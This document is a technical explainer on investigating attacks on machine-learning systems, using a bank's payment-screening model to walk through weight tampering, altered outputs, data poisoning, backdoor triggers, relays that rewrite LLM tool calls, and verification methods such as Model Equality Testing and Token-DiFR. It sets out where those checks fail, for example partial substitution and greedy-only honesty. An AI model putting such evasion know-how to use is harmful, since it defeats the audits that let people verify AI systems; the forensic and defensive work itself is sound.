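A person can notice that a payment makes no sense even when its format, range and destination are all acceptable, but only if the request for approval contains something they can judge. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes the prompt that appears when a command needs a package the computer doesn't have. It shows the package's name and version number and asks whether to proceed. He says that nothing in the prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool and that everyone accepts, though this is one practitioner's impression rather than a measurement.

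In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the rate fell to about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the middle group and 45% for the most experienced.

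A wrong suggestion misled most of these radiologists, even though they were experts with the original image in front of them. The study involved no attacker, but it suggests that many doctors would follow an overwritten diagnosis like the one in OWASP's example. A clerk who approves payments may be in a worse position if the only description of the payment comes from the agent, because the clerk is then comparing one output with another, and a relay can alter both.

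Approval is more useful when the screen shows information from another source. The bank could look up the owner of account B in its own records and display that name next to the supplier's. For packages, Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when. She advises against relying on download counts, because unused-imports was still getting 233 weekly downloads after it was exposed as malware.

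## Finding out which level was attacked

Suppose a customer reports a fraudulent payment that the bank's screen allowed. According to the log, the model received x = (1, 1), a very unusual amount to a new payee, and the payment system received a score of 0.2. An investigator can run the same input through a copy of the model whose files match those the bank approved. This trusted copy returns 0.731, so the screen should have blocked the payment. Either the running model had the wrong parameters, or something changed the score on its way to the payment system.

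If the trusted copy had returned the same low score, the investigator would suspect the input, the training data or an ordinary model error. A second comparison narrows down the cause in either case.

| Trusted copy's score | Second comparison | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Running weights differ from the trusted copy's | Changed parameters |
| Different | Weights match, and the model's signed log has the correct score | Changed output |
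| Different | Weights match, but the model's signed log has the wrong score | Software around the model, or a bit flip that has since disappeared |
| The same | Logged input differs from the customer's original instruction | Changed input |
| The same | Input is genuine, but an older version of the model gets it right | The latest training data |
| The same | Input is genuine, and older versions agree | Evasion, older poisoning or an ordinary error |

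### Checking the running weights and the output path

To check the weights, the investigator computes a cryptographic hash of the weights in memory and compares it with the hash of a trusted copy loaded in the same way. The hash of the stored file may not be comparable, because many systems convert weights to another format when they load them. The investigator has to do this before anyone restarts the system, because a restart reloads the weights from disk and destroys the evidence of a flipped bit. Checking the file on disk also helps, because if the file is intact and only the copy in memory is wrong, the weights changed after loading.

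If the weights match, the investigator needs two logs of the score, one signed by the model's server when it sends the score and one kept by the payment system. If the first log shows 0.731 and the second shows 0.2, the score changed between the server and the payment system.

A bank without these records can still find evidence by rerunning other payments. If the first weight fell from 2 to 0.5, the sum for every payment fell by 1.5·x1. A payment of (1, 0) would have received 0.182 instead of 0.5, while (0, 1) would have received the correct 0.269. If a fraudster overwrites only the scores of their own payments, the scores of other payments stay correct.

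The procedure assumes that the log recorded the input at the point where the model read it. Suppose the bank logs each payment before that point, and the fraudster changes x1 from 1 to 0.4 after the payment is logged but before the model reads it. The payment system receives 0.450, but the trusted copy returns 0.731 for the logged input, so the attack on the input looks like an attack on the parameters or the output.

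### When the trusted copy makes the same mistake

When a genuine input gets a wrong score, the cause may be evasion or an ordinary error. The model's arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the investigator has to look at what the customer did. A series of payments that gets steadily closer to the blocking threshold suggests somebody was searching for it.

Rerunning an input on the trusted copy cannot expose poisoning that the copy already contains. In the earlier example, six training steps on falsely labelled payments lowered the score for (1, 1) to 0.472. If the bank then approved the retrained model as its trusted copy, that copy would also return 0.472 and every checksum would match. A version saved before the retraining would return 0.731, so the investigator could date the change to the retraining. Correctly labelled new records can also change a score, so the investigator would still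 have to examine the records added at that time.

The investigator can look for a backdoor by rerunning the payment with one part of the input changed at a time. If the screen allows a payment with an unusual code in its reference but blocks the same payment without the code, the code changed the decision.

### Why language models are harder to rerun

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs can give different answers even without an attack. The investigator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) or by reusing the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Comparing the new output with the original is valid only if the original service used the same setting.

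Even then, two machines may give different results because computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition matters. In the 16-bit format FP16, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, because 2049 rounds to 2048, but (2048 − 2048) + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on the same software produced 80 different answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

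Special software can make runs repeatable on fixed hardware, but a customer cannot force a provider to use it. Many providers also keep their weights secret, so the customer has no trusted copy and can only use the official service as a reference. Wu and colleagues did this in their test of relays. When they repeated the test, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a warning flag.

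### Model Equality Testing

Since single answers vary, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many. The user sends the same prompts repeatedly to a service and to a reference model, then computes

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

The similarity of two answers is based on how many positions have the same token in both. Suppose the answers are one token long, and the reference says "allow" 80% of the time and "block" otherwise, while the service says each half the time. The average similarity is then 0.68 within the reference's answers, 0.50 within the service's, and 0.50 between the two sets, so D = 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference,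 the user can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D is at least as large.

The test needs only text from the service and a source of genuine reference answers. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove an attack, because providers also compress models to save money.

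The test's main limitation for an investigator is that it measures how a service behaves now, across a few hundred answers, so a relay that rewrote one payment last week could pass it today.

Partial substitution weakens the test further. If only a share ρ of the answers comes from the wrong model, D shrinks to ρ² times its full value. In the example, substituting 20% of the answers reduces D from 0.18 to 0.0072. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from compressed and original Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time at 20% substitution, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

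Honest services also differ in temperature (how randomly tokens are chosen), default instructions and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never detected a 10% substitution. The study proposes a different test, which measures how improbable each response is under a local copy of the claimed model, corrects for the overall temperature, and counts the responses that still stand out. This test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings and falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, however, it never detected an older release of the same model. Unlike Model Equality Testing, it also needs the model's weights.

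In tests by Luo and colleagues, Model Equality Testing flagged 90.0% of responses when a relay altered the request, but only 54.2% when the relay altered a tool call and had the original model reword the text around it. They argue that such rewriting is statistically indistinguishable from honest output, but the test still caught about half of it at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty in any case, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied it to three unofficial services, warns against treating a pass as certification.

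### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, the method developed by Karvonen and colleagues, checks each token against the one a trusted copy would have picked with the same seed. In a common sampling method, the model gives every possible token i a raw score ℓᵢ, the seed determines a random number gᵢ, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. The verifier runs the prompt and the delivered response through the trusted copy and computes, at each position,

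gap = z(token the trusted copy picks) − z(token in the response).

Suppose T is 1, the raw scores for accounts A and B are 5 and 3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 3.9, so the trusted copy picks A. The gap is zero if the response contains A and 1.3 if it contains B. Rounding differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The check also takes less computation than generating the response again, because the model can process all the existing tokens at once.

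The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the seed and the exact sampling method. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with honest runs from different types of GPU. Each figure is the AUC for telling faulty batches from honest ones by their average gap.

| Tokens in the batch | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Cached context compressed to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
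|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 83.2% | 52.8% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.9% | 62.4% |
| 3,000 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.2% |

These figures average over all possible alarm thresholds. An investigator who wants to accuse fewer than 1% of honest providers needs a strict one. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only such thresholds, the AUC for 4-bit weights at 100 tokens fell from 97.8% to 79.2%. Using the same hardware and software as the provider made even the small temperature change detectable within a few thousand tokens.

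Partial substitution is less of a problem when a single response is long enough to test on its own. A 300-token response is nearly long enough to reveal 4-bit weights, so a provider could not easily hide their use by mixing in responses from the original model. Detecting subtler changes takes thousands of tokens, and if the verifier has to combine many responses to get that many, the ones from the original model weaken the evidence.

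Rewording by the same model should also be easier to detect, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test this. The relay's rewording request is a different prompt, so the reworded tokens would often differ from those the trusted copy picks for the original prompt and seed. A single changed account number is harder to judge. Averaging hides one large gap among hundreds of zeros, so the investigator would have to look at the suspicious token itself. Even honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, however, produced about four tokens in 10,000 that the verifier's own settings would have excluded.

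A customer who cannot set the seed can request greedy decoding, which needs none, but a dishonest provider can run the right model only for greedy requests. Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of check on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services that differed from the reference were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

Other ways to verify a run require more from the provider. A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the right model would be conclusive, but one system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues favour attested hardware, which slowed token generation on their test server by less than 3% under heavy load.

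### Tracing a bad behaviour to training records

If the evidence points to the training data, the next task is to find the responsible records. Deleting one record at a time, retraining and checking whether the decision changes can miss them, even with the bank's simple threshold rule. Ten false payments of 40 raised the threshold from 20 to 21.5 and let a payment of 21 through. Deleting any one of them lowers the threshold only to 21.36, so the payment still passes and the test identifies none of the ten. The size of the shift in the threshold is more informative, because deleting a false record lowers it by 0.14, while deleting an honest payment of 10 raises it slightly.

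Retraining a large network once per record would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the shift from gradients, but a single record's effect is spread over billions of parameters and is hard to tell from noise. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method that uses the model's internal values, which are far fewer than its parameters. RepT builds a signature for the bad output and for every training record. Each signature combines the internal values at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the start of the response, which indicates how those values would need to change to make the response more likely. RepT then ranks the records by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output.

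Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Of the 100 records RepT ranked highest, at least 99.9% on average were poisoned. None of the older methods exceeded 9.8%, and random guessing would give 5%. In a second test, they planted 100 false facts among 1,000 examples, and between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 were false. The backdoor test was fairly easy because every poisoned record began with the same trigger, so an investigator who suspected that trigger could have found the records with a text search.

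Tracing 5,000 records took 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The largest model in the 250-document study was pretrained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Checking them all at the faster rate would take about two years, though many machines could share the work.

For image classifiers and similar networks, *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) sorts the training records into groups and repeatedly discards the clean ones. Over 98.4% of the records this method identified were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of all the poisoned records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method performs worse when the training data are unbalanced. The same paper traces attacks on jointly trained models to the participants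 responsible, but only if the server has stored intermediate models and each participant's updates. With secure aggregation, the server would have no individual updates to store.

An investigator who tests suspicious records by training a model on them alone may find no backdoor and wrongly clear them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model trained only on poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, although the same examples reliably plant it when mixed with clean ones. In the bank's poisoned payments, for example, the secret code always appears with an unusual amount and a new payee. Training on these payments alone lowers all the weights, so the screen allows such payments with or without the code. The model learns that only the code matters when its training data also includes correctly labelled records of similar frauds without the code.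 A better test is to remove the suspicious records from the full dataset, retrain and check whether the backdoor disappears.

### Logs that must exist beforehand

An investigator cannot recreate most of this evidence later. For each decision, the bank needs to record the input as it reached the model, the output as it left the model and the output as the payment system received it, along with the model version and hashes of the weights and configuration. For a language model, the log should also include the full prompt, the token IDs, the tokenizer's hash, the sampling settings, the seed, the software and the type of GPU. Regular checksums of the weights in memory show when they changed, and counts of corrected memory errors may reveal attempts to flip bits.

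To trace poisoning, the bank has to keep old versions of the model and the exact data used to train each one, and note who supplied every record and its label. If it saves only the current model, it cannot find out which retraining introduced a mistake.

A customer of a closed model can log the requests it sends and the responses it receives, but not the responses as the provider sent them. If a relay may have changed an account number, the customer has to ask the provider for its record of the response, unless the provider signs tool calls with a scheme such as sign-c.

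An intruder may try to edit the logs as well. The bank can make this detectable by linking the entries:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a cryptographic hash. Changing an old entry changes every later value, so the bank can expose the edit if it has kept a recent hₙ somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Xie and colleagues describe a more elaborate append-only log, which can prove that it contains a given entry and that a later version preserves everything in an earlier one. Neither design prevents an intruder who controls the model's server from recording a false score in the first place, so the payment system should keep its own log with a separate key.

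Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, but nothing public so far shows whether these affect the signatures and hashes used here.

Full logs contain customers' private data, so a bank may prefer to keep only a hash of each input. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy of the payment is genuine, but cannot run the hash through a model. The bank therefore has to keep the inputs for at least as long as customers usually take to report a fraud.
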